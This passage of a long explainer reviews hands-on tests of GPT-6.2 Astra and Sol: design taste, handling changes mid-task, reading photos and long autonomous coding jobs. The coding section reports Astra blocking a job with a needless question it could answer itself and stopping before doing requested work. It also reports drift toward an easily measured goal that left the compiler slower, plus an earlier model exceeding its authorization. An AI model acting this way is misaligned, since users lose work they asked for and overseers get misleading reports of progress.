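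数字生命卡兹克 came to the opposite conclusion and put it far more rudely, saying that apart from 3D work, Astra's taste was nowhere near Claude's. However, the main example was a short film about ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. The reviewer gave Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Astra the same instructions, and found Astra's version so bad that it seemed like a joke. The film had to follow OpenAI's visual style without looking official, stick to researched facts and move in time with original music, whereas Zhang's prompt for the atlas had almost no requirements. Both reviewers could be right if Astra designs well when it can choose the subject and less well when it has to meet someone else's brief, but neither tested that directly.

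Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, criticized Astra's designs for a different reason, their recognizable "house style". This is compatible with Zhang's praise, because a page can be handsome and still resemble the model's other pages, and a reviewer who looks at only one atlas can't see the resemblance.

A simple way to test for a house style would be to ask Astra for three unrelated sites, such as a family organizer, a skateboard shop and a funeral home, each in a new conversation. The tester would mix these with three sites that another model made from the same prompts, then ask a friend to sort the six into two groups of three by which model made them. There are ten ways to do this, so the friend has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. A correct answer would hint at a house style, and a correct answer from a second friend would be much stronger evidence. A house style would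 probably bother a shop that wants to stand out from its competitors, but it may not bother a family that only sees its own site.

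## Changing the plan while the model is working

A website built from one prompt tests how well the model guesses at the start. People also change their minds later and expect the model to alter one part of the work without damaging the rest. Eric Hal Schwartz tested this in TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT’s GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change*, published on 27 November. According to the headline, GPT-6.2 handled the change of plan without forgetting the original instructions.

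Schwartz had two complaints about ChatGPT before the test. It wrote impressively detailed answers that left out some of the requirements, and when asked to fix one omission, it sometimes dropped another part of the original instructions. A tester needs to keep these faults apart, because a change to the plan can't have caused the model to lose a requirement that was already missing.

The model was probably the conversational version of Sol, which had started to reach ChatGPT's ordinary chat window four days earlier. If so, the good verdict is weak evidence about Astra, or about either model working as an agent. The improvement is also hard to credit to this release, because a pass by GPT-6.2 could reflect progress that older models had already made. When ChatGPT still ran on GPT-5.5, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has stopped taking your prompts so literally* reported the impression that it had become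 more likely to carry a correction through the rest of a conversation.

### Three kinds of change

"Halfway through" can mean while the model is still working, or after it has answered and the user wants something else. In either case, the new request may contradict an earlier one. The examples below come from an imaginary trip to Portugal.

| Kind of change | Example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
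| Message during the run | "Add a day in Porto," while the model is comparing hotels | Check what it has already done, keep what still fits and replan the rest |
| Follow-up after the work is finished | "Make it five days," after the model delivers a four-day plan | Extend the plan without dropping the other requirements |
| Contradictory demand | "Be in Porto by 10 a.m.," after "Nothing before 9 a.m." | Decide which demand holds, find a way to meet both, or ask |

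The model has to interpret the new message together with the old ones. It may ignore a budget set earlier if it treats the new message as a fresh request, or deliver the plan the user has just abandoned if it gives the old messages too much weight.

### Messages during the run

Users could interrupt ChatGPT well before GPT-6.2. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button that let users add context or corrections without starting over. OpenAI aimed the button mainly at users of GPT-5 Pro and Deep Research, which took far longer to answer than ordinary chat.

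For developers, OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* explains how this works with the GPT-6 family. In its example, the model is drafting a project plan for a task-tracking app when the user adds that one developer must be able to finish the work in two weeks. The update then goes through four steps:

1. The developer's software sends the new message, along with the ID of the response in progress.
2. OpenAI's server confirms that the message is in the queue. The model has not acted on it yet.
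3. The server finishes the current piece of output and any work that OpenAI's own tools have already started.
4. The server starts a new response that takes the message into account and keeps the original settings.

If the model needs a tool result or an approval from the developer's software, the message waits in the queue until that arrives.

Steering does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. Suppose an agent is booking a hotel in Lisbon when the user writes "Skip Lisbon." The booking may still go through, and the model then has to find and cancel it. The new plan could look correct while the user is still paying for the room, so the tester should check the bookings as well as the plan.

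The difficulty depends heavily on when the update is sent. In OpenAI's example, it goes out as soon as the first response starts, when there is almost nothing to redo. If a message arrives too late, the first response finishes normally and the server handles the update in a second one, so the tester may believe they interrupted the model when they actually sent a follow-up. It helps to note what the model had finished when the message went out.

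If a message sent while the model is working gets lost, the model can appear to have ignored it. In the API, queued messages last only as long as the connection, and OpenAI warns developers not to assume that a waiting message survives a disconnect. Testers who use ChatGPT or Codex see less of this process. If the final plan doesn't reflect the change at all, they should first check that their message appears in the conversation.

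According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra could take in new requirements, change course and answer side questions without losing track of the larger task. A side question doesn't change the original request, so the model should answer it and then carry on. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) covers a similar problem for agents that move through a physical space. The agent receives an extra task before it has finished its original sequence, and has to do that task and then resume the sequence from wherever it has ended up. A tester could try the same thing with the trip by asking whether it rains much in Porto in May. The model fails if it describes the weather well but never finishes the last two days of the plan.

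### Willison's follow-up

Willison published the exact wording of the session in which he requested a square video of his two walking cities. He first asked Astra for "the first 10 seconds" of both animations, with "tastefully positioned" labels. He later followed up with only "OK make it 20s".

Astra had to infer that "it" meant the video, that "the first 10 seconds" now meant the first 20, and that every other requirement still held. The originals were animations running on web pages, so the model needed footage of the next 10 seconds, with the labels still in place. Playing the old video at half speed or twice in a row would have given the right length but the wrong contents.

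Willison reported no problem with the 20-second video. Anyone can check its length and dimensions in a media player, and see at the 15-second mark whether the labels are still there and the animations have progressed. If the labels were in the right place in the 10-second version, there was no reason to move them in the longer one, though whether they are tasteful is a matter of opinion.

This change was easy because only one number was different and the model could rerun much the same job. "Make it vertical for phones" would have been harder. The model would have had to change the square shape while keeping the order of the halves, the text of the labels and the length. It would also have had to decide whether to crop the animations or add empty space around them, which the original request does not specify.

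### When the new demand conflicts with an old one

Some contradictions are easy to resolve. If a user asks for five days "instead of four", the model should use the newer number. But users can also create conflicts without noticing. For example, a couple travelling from Lisbon to Porto might refuse to start before 9 a.m. but also want to arrive by 10, when the train takes about three hours. A poor model would book a 6:30 a.m. train, ignoring the first request. A better one might move the journey to the evening before, which satisfies both requests, or, if the couple already have dinner plans in Lisbon, ask which request matters more to them.

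OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra, which responds with questions more often than earlier models, might stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. A tester who sends a change and goes to lunch may come back to a question instead of a plan. Stopping is reasonable if the demands really conflict, but annoying if the question is only whether "five days" includes the day of arrival.

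The old instruction may also be in a file that the user has forgotten. Coding agents often read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more sensitive to these files than its predecessors were. Unclear or conflicting guidance in them could make it pause too early. OpenAI suggests telling the model that the user's instructions come first and asking it to quote the line that made it pause. A tester should check these files for the old instruction before concluding that the model ignored the change.

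Withdrawing a request can affect other steps too. In a test item from the AI software vendor Opper, a user asks an assistant to put a company dinner in the calendar and set a reminder, then drops the reminder. To pass, the model must update its plan and not schedule a reminder. In the answer Opper published, the model also removed the step of waiting for the user to choose how many days ahead the reminder should come. It kept the other steps, including finding the dinner's date in the user's email and checking the calendar for conflicts. However, the answer only describes what the model would do, which is easier than doing it.

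### How researchers test the same skill

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which adds interruptions to 165 web tasks that people have verified. At varying points in a task, a simulated user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement. The agent works in a realistic online shop, a shop's management system, a discussion forum, a map service and a site for sharing code. A task can take up to 30 calls to the model. The underlying tasks come with programs that check the outcome, so promising to make a change isn't enough.

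*SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents on ten kinds of change during a task. Seven affect the agent's surroundings and come without a message from the user, such as another programmer editing the code or a tool's interface changing. In the other three, the user reveals a new requirement, corrects the agent or revises the goal. To pass, the agent has to meet the requirements that apply after the change and preserve any earlier work that is still valid. A model that deletes everything and starts again can therefore fail even if it delivers the new feature.

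*SWE-Shift* also requires each change to matter to the task and leave at least one way to finish it. Informal testers can easily break either rule. If the original trip already ended in Porto, asking for Porto doesn't show whether the model can adapt to a change. If the new budget won't cover five nights anywhere, even a perfect model will fail.

*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms, changing the instruction early, midway or late in the task. It defines these stages by what the robot has done. In a pick-and-place task, these are approaching the object, grasping or lifting it, and carrying it to its destination. If the robot never reaches the chosen stage, the researchers record that they did not deliver the change, rather than counting the trial as a refusal to adapt.

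After each change, the researchers discard the actions the robot had planned under the old instruction. The robot then gets a new allowance of 300 steps for the revised task, so a late change doesn't leave it with less time. The test continues after the robot succeeds, to see whether the result lasts. Discarding the old actions makes one part of the job easier for the robot than for GPT-6.2, which has to decide how much of a half-finished trip plan is still useful.

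InterruptBench dates from April and *SWE-Shift* from October, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2. They are useful here mainly as models for a better home test.

### Scoring a changed trip plan

A tester can do something similar without any special software. Suppose the original prompt asks for a trip to Portugal for two people, with eight requirements:

1. The trip lasts four days.
2. It ends in Lisbon.
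3. It costs at most €1,200 in total.
4. All travel within Portugal is by train or bus.
5. Every day includes a vegetarian dinner.
6. Nothing starts before 9 a.m.
7. Every day includes a museum.
8. The plan is a single table with one row per day.

After the model has chosen hotels but before it finishes, the tester writes, "Make it five days and end in Porto." This changes the first two requirements. The other six still apply, but they create new work because the fifth day needs its own museum, dinner and row in the table, and the budget falls from €300 to €240 a day.

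The tester should score the two changes separately from the six other requirements, because a single total hides what went wrong:

| What the model does | Changes made | Others kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message | 0 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Adds the day but still ends in Lisbon, and goes over budget | 1 of 2 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Makes both changes but forgets the museums and the 9 a.m. rule | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
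| Makes both changes and keeps everything else | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

The first three plans all score 75%, but they need different fixes. Sending the message again might work for the first. The third has the fault Schwartz complained about, and another correction could make it worse.

Two extra runs, each in a new conversation, help explain a low score. One uses the original prompt unchanged. If that plan also includes an 8 a.m. train, the model may have been ignoring the 9 a.m. rule from the start. The other gives the model all eight final requirements at once. If the plan still goes over €1,200, the trip may be too expensive, and the interruption is probably not the cause.

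A plan can meet all eight requirements and still contain errors. It might end in Porto but keep a last night in a Lisbon hotel from the old version. The model might also replace a good restaurant on the first day for no reason. The tester can count leftovers and needless changes separately. A switch to a cheaper hotel on the first night isn't needless if the savings help pay for the extra day.

An unreliable model can still get a perfect score in one run. If it has a 95% chance of keeping each of the six unchanged requirements, independently of the others, it keeps all six in about 74% of runs (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). Roughly three in four testers would then see nothing forgotten, as Schwartz did, and would need repeated trials to find the problem.

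## Understanding photographs

In late November, a TechRadar writer also tested whether GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at interpreting pictures, setting the new model six visual challenges in *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*. 송 (2026) describes three of the challenges for the Korean news site Wikitree in *GPT-6.2 사진 이해 점수 71.7%* (roughly, "GPT-6.2 scores 71.7% for understanding photos").

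OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on its own test of image understanding, up from 47.4% for GPT-6. If that improvement carried over to people's holiday photos, GPT-6.2 would make just over half as many mistakes as GPT-6. OpenAI's claim probably refers to the conversational version of Sol, since OpenAI listed image understanding among that version's gains. OpenAI's announcement of 17 November has sections on professional documents, computer use, web design and code, but none on images.

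The writer tested everyday uses, such as identifying plants, looking up landmarks and working out the settings on a washing machine in a holiday rental. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 got the same photos and prompts, which told them to rely only on what they could see and not to search for more information. The writer judged how accurately each model read the picture and whether GPT-6.2's answer was more useful. Few of the other hands-on tests included the older model, so this one shows more clearly what the upgrade changed.

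### What the models made of the photos

The first challenge used two photos, so these four cover three challenges:

| Photo | Challenge | Both models | GPT-6.2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascais, a seaside town in Portugal | Name the place | Cascais (right) | Suggested that a gull was a yellow-legged gull |
| A rock arch at sunset in Biarritz, France | Name the place | Portugal (wrong) | Mentioned the west coast of France as an alternative |
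| A notice at St Mary's Church in Whitby, England | Spot the joke without a hint | Explained the joke (right) | Was firmer about which church it was |
| The writer's relatives at Scarborough station in 1964 | Work out the date and the situation | 1962, a press photo, perhaps of an entertainer (two years out, otherwise right) | Suggested that two of the people were the third one's parents (right) |

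The Cascais photo had no obvious landmark or readable place name. Both models cited the Portuguese stone paving in the bottom right corner. The paving is a good clue to the country, but Lisbon and Rio de Janeiro have the same kind, so something else must have led the models to Cascais, even if it was only a lucky guess at a popular resort. GPT-6.2 sounded much more confident, but the writer found the two answers about equally useful.

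For the Biarritz photo, both models used the sunset to work out which way the coast faced. The reasoning was clever but couldn't distinguish France from Portugal, where the sun also sets over the sea. The writer conceded that a person would also struggle with a picture of one rock in the water, and recommended photos with several small clues. If both photos were in the same conversation, the first answer may also have nudged the models toward Portugal again. A tester can rule that out by starting a new conversation for each photo. Uploading a screenshot of the photo also helps, because phones often store GPS coordinates in the original file.

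The family photo, which had appeared in a local newspaper, produced the most surprising answers. The models dated it from the women's hairstyles and handbags and the design of the railway carriage. They also guessed that the woman leaning out of the train might be an entertainer, and she was a dancer. GPT-6.2 also suggested that the two people on the platform were her parents. This is weaker evidence of close observation, because "her parents" is a sensible guess for almost any photo of an older couple seeing off a younger woman at a station. The writer could confirm the suggestion, but someone with a box of unlabeled pictures could not, and the article recommends treating such answers as leads to follow up. It also advises readers to think about privacy before uploading family photos.

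The writer found the answers about the joke and the family slightly finer and more decisive, but saw no clear gain on places. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's score. Both models could place the Cascais photo and neither could place the Biarritz one, which left little room for an improvement to show. Even if the 24-point gain applied exactly, only one or two photos in six would go from wrong to right.

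### How a photo becomes input

AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Vision* explains that ChatGPT has no separate program for reading text or recognizing objects in a picture. The same model handles the image and the words. The usual method goes as follows, with typical sizes that vary from one model to another:

1. The software shrinks the photo. A phone picture of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels might become 1,280 × 960.
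2. It cuts the smaller picture into square patches. At 32 × 32 pixels each, there are 40 across and 30 down, or 1,200 in total.
3. Each patch holds 1,024 pixels, with a number for red, green and blue in each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The model multiplies these by weights it learned in training and gets a new list, the same length as the one it uses for a token of text. It also adds information about where the patch was.
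4. The model processes the patches together with the question. If the user asks about a street sign, information from the patches that show the sign can influence the answer.

Shrinking the photograph in the first step can erase small details. Each pixel in the smaller picture replaces about ten in the original. Letters 30 pixels tall on a shop sign shrink to about 10, which is usually enough to read. Letters 12 pixels tall shrink to fewer than 4, and at that size an 8 and a B look much the same. The model still has to write something, so it may write a plausible word for a shop sign without indicating that the word is a guess.

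Cropping often solves this. If the user crops the photo to the 1,280 × 960 pixels around the sign, the software doesn't need to shrink it and the letters stay 12 pixels tall. A tester who gets a wrong answer about a small detail should crop the photo and ask again in a new conversation. A correct second answer suggests that the first was wrong because the model received too few pixels.

### Six questions about one washing machine

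"Understanding photos" covers several skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Suppose a guest in a rented flat photographs a washing machine with German labels. These questions about the same photo test different skills:

| Skill | Question | How a plausible wrong answer arises | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | "Which model is this?" | The machine resembles a more common one | Look at the plate inside the door |
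| Reading text | "What are the labels on the dial?" | The model fills in blurred letters with a likely word | Crop the photo, or compare letter by letter |
| Counting | "How many programs does it have?" | Similar marks run together, or the model gives a typical number | Count them, or ask for a numbered list |
| Judging position | "Which program is selected?" | The camera was off to one side, so the pointer seems to line up with its neighbor | Take another photo from straight in front |
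| Inferring a place | "Which country am I in?" | German labels suggest Germany, but shops in Austria sell the same machine | Ask what else would fit, and which clue would decide |
| Giving advice | "How do I wash a wool sweater?" | The advice about wool is right but the model has misread the dial | Compare the manual and the label in the sweater |

Misidentifying a plant can be dangerous. Wild carrot and poison hemlock both have flat clusters of small white flowers. Wild carrot's stem is hairy and hemlock's is smooth with purple blotches, but a photo of the flowers may not show the stem. Eating a plant because a chatbot identified it is therefore unsafe.

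Counting is a particular weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) compares models, including GPT-6 Astra, on many visual skills and gives them three attempts at each question. On average, the models answered 16.0% of counting questions correctly at least once, compared with 31.6% of questions on recognizing text and 39.2% on working out directions from another point of view. For 61.8% of the counting questions, no model gave a correct answer. The questions are difficult, so these results don't mean that a model will usually miscount three cups on a table, but counts are probably the answers to check first.

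Judging position from a photo is hard partly because the photo is flat. When a tourist seems to be holding up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the hand and the tower overlap in the picture but are far apart in reality. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyzes the failures of 24 models and attributes 15% of the failures on still images to mistaking an overlap for a real alignment. Letting models work as agents reduced most kinds of error by 19% to 37%, but this kind fell only from 102 failures to 101.

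*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar problem with interactive 3D puzzles, modeled on the tests websites use to block bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, compared with 153 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Misjudging depth was the most common cause of failure for every model. Even on puzzles that supplied a new screenshot after each move, misreading the picture caused 85 of the 129 failures. Asking a model to look again at the same photo may therefore achieve little, whereas a photo from a different angle gives it new information.

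Advice depends on the other skills. If the model reads the washing machine's labels correctly 95% of the time and the position of the dial 90% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets both right about 86% of the time, and its advice could still be wrong when it does. Even so, models have improved quickly at some tasks of this kind. The research group Epoch AI tests whether models can find the mistake in a badly assembled piece of IKEA furniture from a photo. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was right about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model of November 2025.

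### A right answer that doesn't need the picture

The notice in Whitby asks visitors to stop asking staff where Dracula's grave is. Both models identified the humor and the staff's weariness, and explained the connection with Bram Stoker's novel, which is partly set in the town. GPT-6.2 added that the joke comes from the contrast between the supernatural subject and the tone of an office memo.

The photo was needed only for reading the notice. Anyone who knows *Dracula* could do the rest from the notice's words, and could probably name the church too, because St Mary's and its graveyard appear in the book. GPT-6.2's firmer identification may therefore come from better recall of the novel, or just a greater tendency to give definite answers, rather than from better vision.

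A tester can check whether the model needed the photo by typing only the notice's text into a new conversation. If the model still explains the joke and names St Mary's, those answers don't show that it recognized the building. The tester can also cover the text in the photo and ask which church it shows, or could ask how many screws hold the notice to the wall, which general knowledge can't answer.

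### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers have built a much larger test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from questions that look very easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, the model has to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, and 316 of them include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

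The researchers started from social-media posts about silly mistakes by AI models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was simple to explain, needed no expertise and would make a wrong answer look absurd. At least one of five models from the spring, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, adds that at least three of four people had to answer each original question correctly. People also made mistakes, averaging 90.8%.

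Each of the 136 question families has an original and three close variants with different wording, objects or layout. A model passes a family on the strict measure only if it gets all four questions right on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models could not search the web or run code.

Both GPT-6.2 models were among the 18 that Kelly and colleagues tested, and Astra came first. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure. Faisal gives these results for individual models:

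| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | – | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.3% on a single try and came second on the strict measure (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Google made the exam and its own models trailed both of OpenAI's, so the ranking is hard to attribute to favoritism.

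Astra's two scores also imply that its errors are concentrated in a small number of families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get 16 in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but it did so 92.4% of the time. A model with an excellent average can therefore keep getting one particular kind of picture wrong.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so the models made nearly twice as many visual errors per image question as errors of any kind per text question, and possibly more. Extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text, so someone whose photo question fails at high effort may do better to crop the picture than to pay for max effort.

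The exam is the closest thing to an independent vision score for GPT-6.2, but the 97.8% combines text and image questions. That score also can't be used to confirm OpenAI's 71.7%, which comes from a different test and is probably for the chat version of Sol. Google keeps 432 of the questions private so that AI companies can't train their models on them. The other 112 are public, so anyone with a ChatGPT subscription can upload the neon sign and see whether the model answers "green; yellow; white; blue; blue" four times in a row.

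## Long coding projects left to run on their own

Before the release, Theo Browne gave GPT-6.2 Astra large jobs, including a programming project that it worked on for eleven days without improving anything. He described them in his feedback letter to OpenAI. The published version, "Why I hate GPT-6.2 Astra", had over a million views within a day, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) (roughly, "Soaring benchmarks, failed hands-on tests: the new GPT-6.2 exposes OpenAI's weak spot").

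In September, Browne, posting as Theo, called the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, "unbelievably powerful" and recommended it for making apps faster, as long as it had the tools to verify its changes. He therefore had no obvious reason to want the new Astra to fail. The newsletter Latent Space, which used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, described it as a fully capable AI engineer. So people expected the new Astra to cope with long jobs.

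新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI stumbles: GPT-6.2 Astra called 'worst ever', staff drop it overnight") reports that he also predicted how opinion would change. On day 1, impressive results from single prompts would fill social media. On day 2, users would notice how many tokens they were spending for little progress. By day 5 they would be asking whether Sol was better, and by day 14 most would have stopped using Astra as their default. Whether or not his dates were right, first-day coverage favors short jobs, because people can post a 3D scene within an hour of a release but can't finish a week-long project that day.

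### A game level stuck on a file name

In a letter that Willison published in part, Browne says he typed "/goal make a new level for Outer Wilds". *Outer Wilds* is a game about exploring a small solar system, and the /goal command tells the agent to keep working until it reaches the objective. Two hours later the job was "blocked" because Astra had a question for him: "does r24's reviewer write it's clips to 24_g521.mp4 or 24_p11.mp4?"

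Browne had no way of knowing. In the same passage he wrote that Astra can bring in many subagents and manage them pretty well, and the question probably grew out of that. A long job usually goes through these steps:

1. The main agent divides the goal into parts, such as terrain, puzzles and testing.
2. It writes a prompt for each part and gives it to a subagent. The subagent usually sees that prompt and the project's files, but not everything the main agent has read.
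3. The subagents work at the same time and save their results as files. One might play the level and record video clips for another to review.
4. Each subagent sends back a short report. The main agent combines the reports, tests the level and starts another round.

"r24" may mean round 24, and the "reviewer" is probably a subagent that checks video of the level. After that many rounds, the main agent's notes could contain hundreds of such names. They appear in the same text as Browne's prompt, and nothing marks them as names he has never seen. The model has to infer what the user knows, and here it got that wrong. It also didn't list the files in the folder, an easy check that would probably have shown which name the reviewer had used.

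Asking before acting is sometimes right. OpenAI had good reason to want a more cautious model, having just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't stay within its authorization. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave the new Astra 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark called GDPx, compared with 9.3% for the previous best model, Claude Fable 5.2. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asks for permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data. The same caution may lead it to ask about smaller matters, such as a video clip.

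The useful distinction is who can answer:

| Question | Who can answer it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which file name did the reviewer use? | The agent | Look in the folder |
| Should the level be frightening? | The user, but a wrong guess is easy to fix | Choose, and mention the choice at the end |
| May I overwrite the original game files? | Only the user | Ask, and work on something else in the meantime |

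After the September release, the newsletter Creator Economy suggested prompting GPT-6 Astra to make reasonable decisions within the agreed scope, ask only for essential information or approval, and "complete any unblocked work first". Its reviewer felt that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to just get something done, so this complaint is older than GPT-6.2. The instruction may not be enough, because the reviewer also found that the model ignored some of the written rules for producing a podcast.

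Browne instead used cron, a scheduler that starts programs at set times, to run other agents whose only job was to check whether Astra had asked another silly question and got stuck. If such an agent runs every 15 minutes, a blocked job waits seven or eight minutes on average, rather than until the user wakes up. However, he was now also paying for the agents that did the checking.

Most testers would never encounter this fault. Suppose a job has a 10% chance each hour of stopping for a needless question. A 15-minute job, such as Caswell's family website, would finish without stopping about 97% of the time, but a 24-hour job would finish without stopping only about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08).

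### Eleven days on a compiler

Browne's longest test used ts-rust, his project to rewrite the TypeScript compiler in Rust. The compiler checks code written in TypeScript, a popular language for web programs, for certain mistakes and translates it into JavaScript, which browsers can run. A version in Rust, a language for writing fast programs, could save programmers a lot of waiting, but it has to treat millions of existing programs the same way the original does.

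These are the results Browne gave for the project, as 极客公园 and 新智元 report them:

| Model | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier OpenAI models | – | Over $300,000 | No real progress |
| Claude Opus | About two weeks | About $20,000 | Finished the job |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, told to improve speed and size | 7 days | – | No improvements, and a compiler 56% slower |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, told to forget size and improve speed | 4 days | – | No changes |

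Opus and Astra may not have had equally hard tasks. Astra made the compiler slower, so a working version must already have existed. Astra was probably trying to improve a finished program, and the easy improvements may already have been made. That would excuse a week without progress, but not handing back a slower compiler, because an agent that finds no improvement can leave the code alone.

Browne had asked for a faster compiler and added that it should be smaller, but Astra concentrated on the size. The two goals often conflict in Rust, where a programmer can write one general function and the Rust compiler makes a separate copy for each type of data. The copies take up space, but they run fast because each is built for its own type. Replacing them with one shared version makes the program smaller but often slower, because it has to look up the right operation each time the function runs.

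Size is also much easier to measure. One short command returns a file's exact length. Speed varies by a few percent between runs, depends on which program the compiler is processing, and takes many repetitions to measure well. An agent looking for signs of progress can therefore gradually focus on size without deciding that it matters more.

The damage can build up in small steps. Take an imaginary compiler that is 20 MB in size and needs 10 seconds for a test program. Each change makes it 5% smaller but 7.7% slower:

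| Changes made | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 MB | 10.0 s |
| 1 | 19.0 MB | 10.8 s |
| 3 | 17.1 MB | 12.5 s |
| 6 | 14.7 MB | 15.6 s |

An agent that compares each version only with the one before sees six modest trades, when comparing with the original would show by the third change that a quarter more time is too much. A better prompt would set one goal and one limit, such as "Make it faster, and don't let the file grow by more than 5%," and tell the agent to compare every version with the original.

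Mowshowitz writes that Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wants, so mission creep (a job gradually turning into a different one) is common. Browne's compiler looks like an example, although nobody has shown that Astra's training caused the drift.

After Browne told Astra to drop the size work, the next four days produced no changes. That can be an honest result, since a good engineer might test fifty ideas and find that none of them helps. But if the slower compiler was still in place, Astra could easily have improved it by restoring the old one, because programmers keep every earlier version of their code.

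Jump Trading, a trading firm and OpenAI customer, had a much better experience. 极客公园 reports that the firm used GPT-6.2 to beat a three-year-old hardware optimization record within a day. Companies choose which successes to announce, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a record is usually a single number, which leaves the model less room to optimize for the wrong thing.

### Two levels called "Bellwether"

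Browne and a friend each asked Astra to design a unique level, for two different games. Both got a watery level with bells, and both levels were called "Bellwether".

A language model gives some ideas a much higher probability than others, so it can give the same idea to many users who ask for "something unique", just as many people asked for a random number between 1 and 10 choose 7. Each user sees the idea once and may find it charming. Shipper's remark about a recognizable "house style" in Astra's designs suggests a similar tendency in how pages look.

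Two matching levels aren't enough to estimate how often this happens. If Astra proposed "Bellwether" in 5% of cases, two particular people would both get it only once in 400 attempts. But many pairs of friends compare results, and only a pair with a match has a reason to report it. A hundred requests in fresh conversations would be enough to estimate the frequency, and they would cost far less than a week of compiler work.

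Adding subagents may not help, because they are copies of the same model and are likely to suggest the same ideas. It is probably better to ask for twenty ideas in one list, each of which must differ from the ones before it.

### Jobs that end early and reports that are hard to read

Dan Shipper's team at Every had a different problem with real programming work. According to 新智元, Astra investigated thoroughly and went through everything on the to-do list, but often stopped before doing the work. Unlike Browne's game level, these jobs weren't held up by an unanswered question.

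The model marks a job as finished without any outside check unless the user supplies a test that it must pass. After an hour of reading code, it has a long, well-organized list of findings, which looks much like the finished product of a research job but is only a start if the user wanted the bugs fixed. Asking for "a version in which all 40 tests pass" gives the model a much clearer place to stop than asking it to "sort out the login problems".

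Some statistical evidence suggests that the new models do less work per job. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) uses data from Agent Duel, where pairs of models compete on developers' real tasks and people vote on the results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used ordinary amounts of reasoning compared with their opponents. The 6.2 models used so much less that micjm calls them "underthinking outliers". If nothing had changed, a drop in reasoning as large as Astra's would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000, and one as large as Sol's about once in 8,000.

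These figures make Every's complaint more plausible because they come from many people's jobs, but they don't prove that the models stop too soon. OpenAI had advertised better results with fewer output tokens, and a model that finds a shorter route to the same answer would also reason less. The figures have little bearing on the compiler, which had enough time.

Shipper also disliked Astra's writing, which was meant to be brief and practical but was so compressed that the meaning of a sentence became clear only at the last word. Browne called a similar problem "Astra jargon", and it persisted even after he begged the model in its standing instructions to use the simplest possible words. When he once asked why his worktrees (extra copies of a project, which let several agents work side by side) had become slow, Astra wrote four long paragraphs about how the package manager stores its files.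 Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same question in one sentence, saying that his solid-state drive was too slow.

数字生命卡兹克 had the same trouble with Astra's plan for the comment section on AIHOT, which was short but left the reviewer completely lost. Three testers with different jobs, one of them working in Chinese, had much the same complaint. This matters for long projects because someone who comes back after eight hours has only the report to go on. If it is unclear, they have to read the code or trust the model.

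Two other well-known testers gave shorter verdicts. Matt Shumer posted "basically unusable, not recommended" eight minutes after the launch, though he had used Astra before the release. He had earlier been enthusiastic about GPT-6 Astra, so dislike of OpenAI is an unlikely explanation. But he refused to say more about the model, so readers can't tell which jobs went wrong. Ethan Mollick got an interactive space elevator out of Astra but found it very unstable, odd and harder to steer. According to 极客公园, he called it the first OpenAI frontier release since GPT-4.5 without a visible improvement. His verdict counts for more than Shumer's because he reported a success as well as a complaint.

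### Finding other people's mistakes

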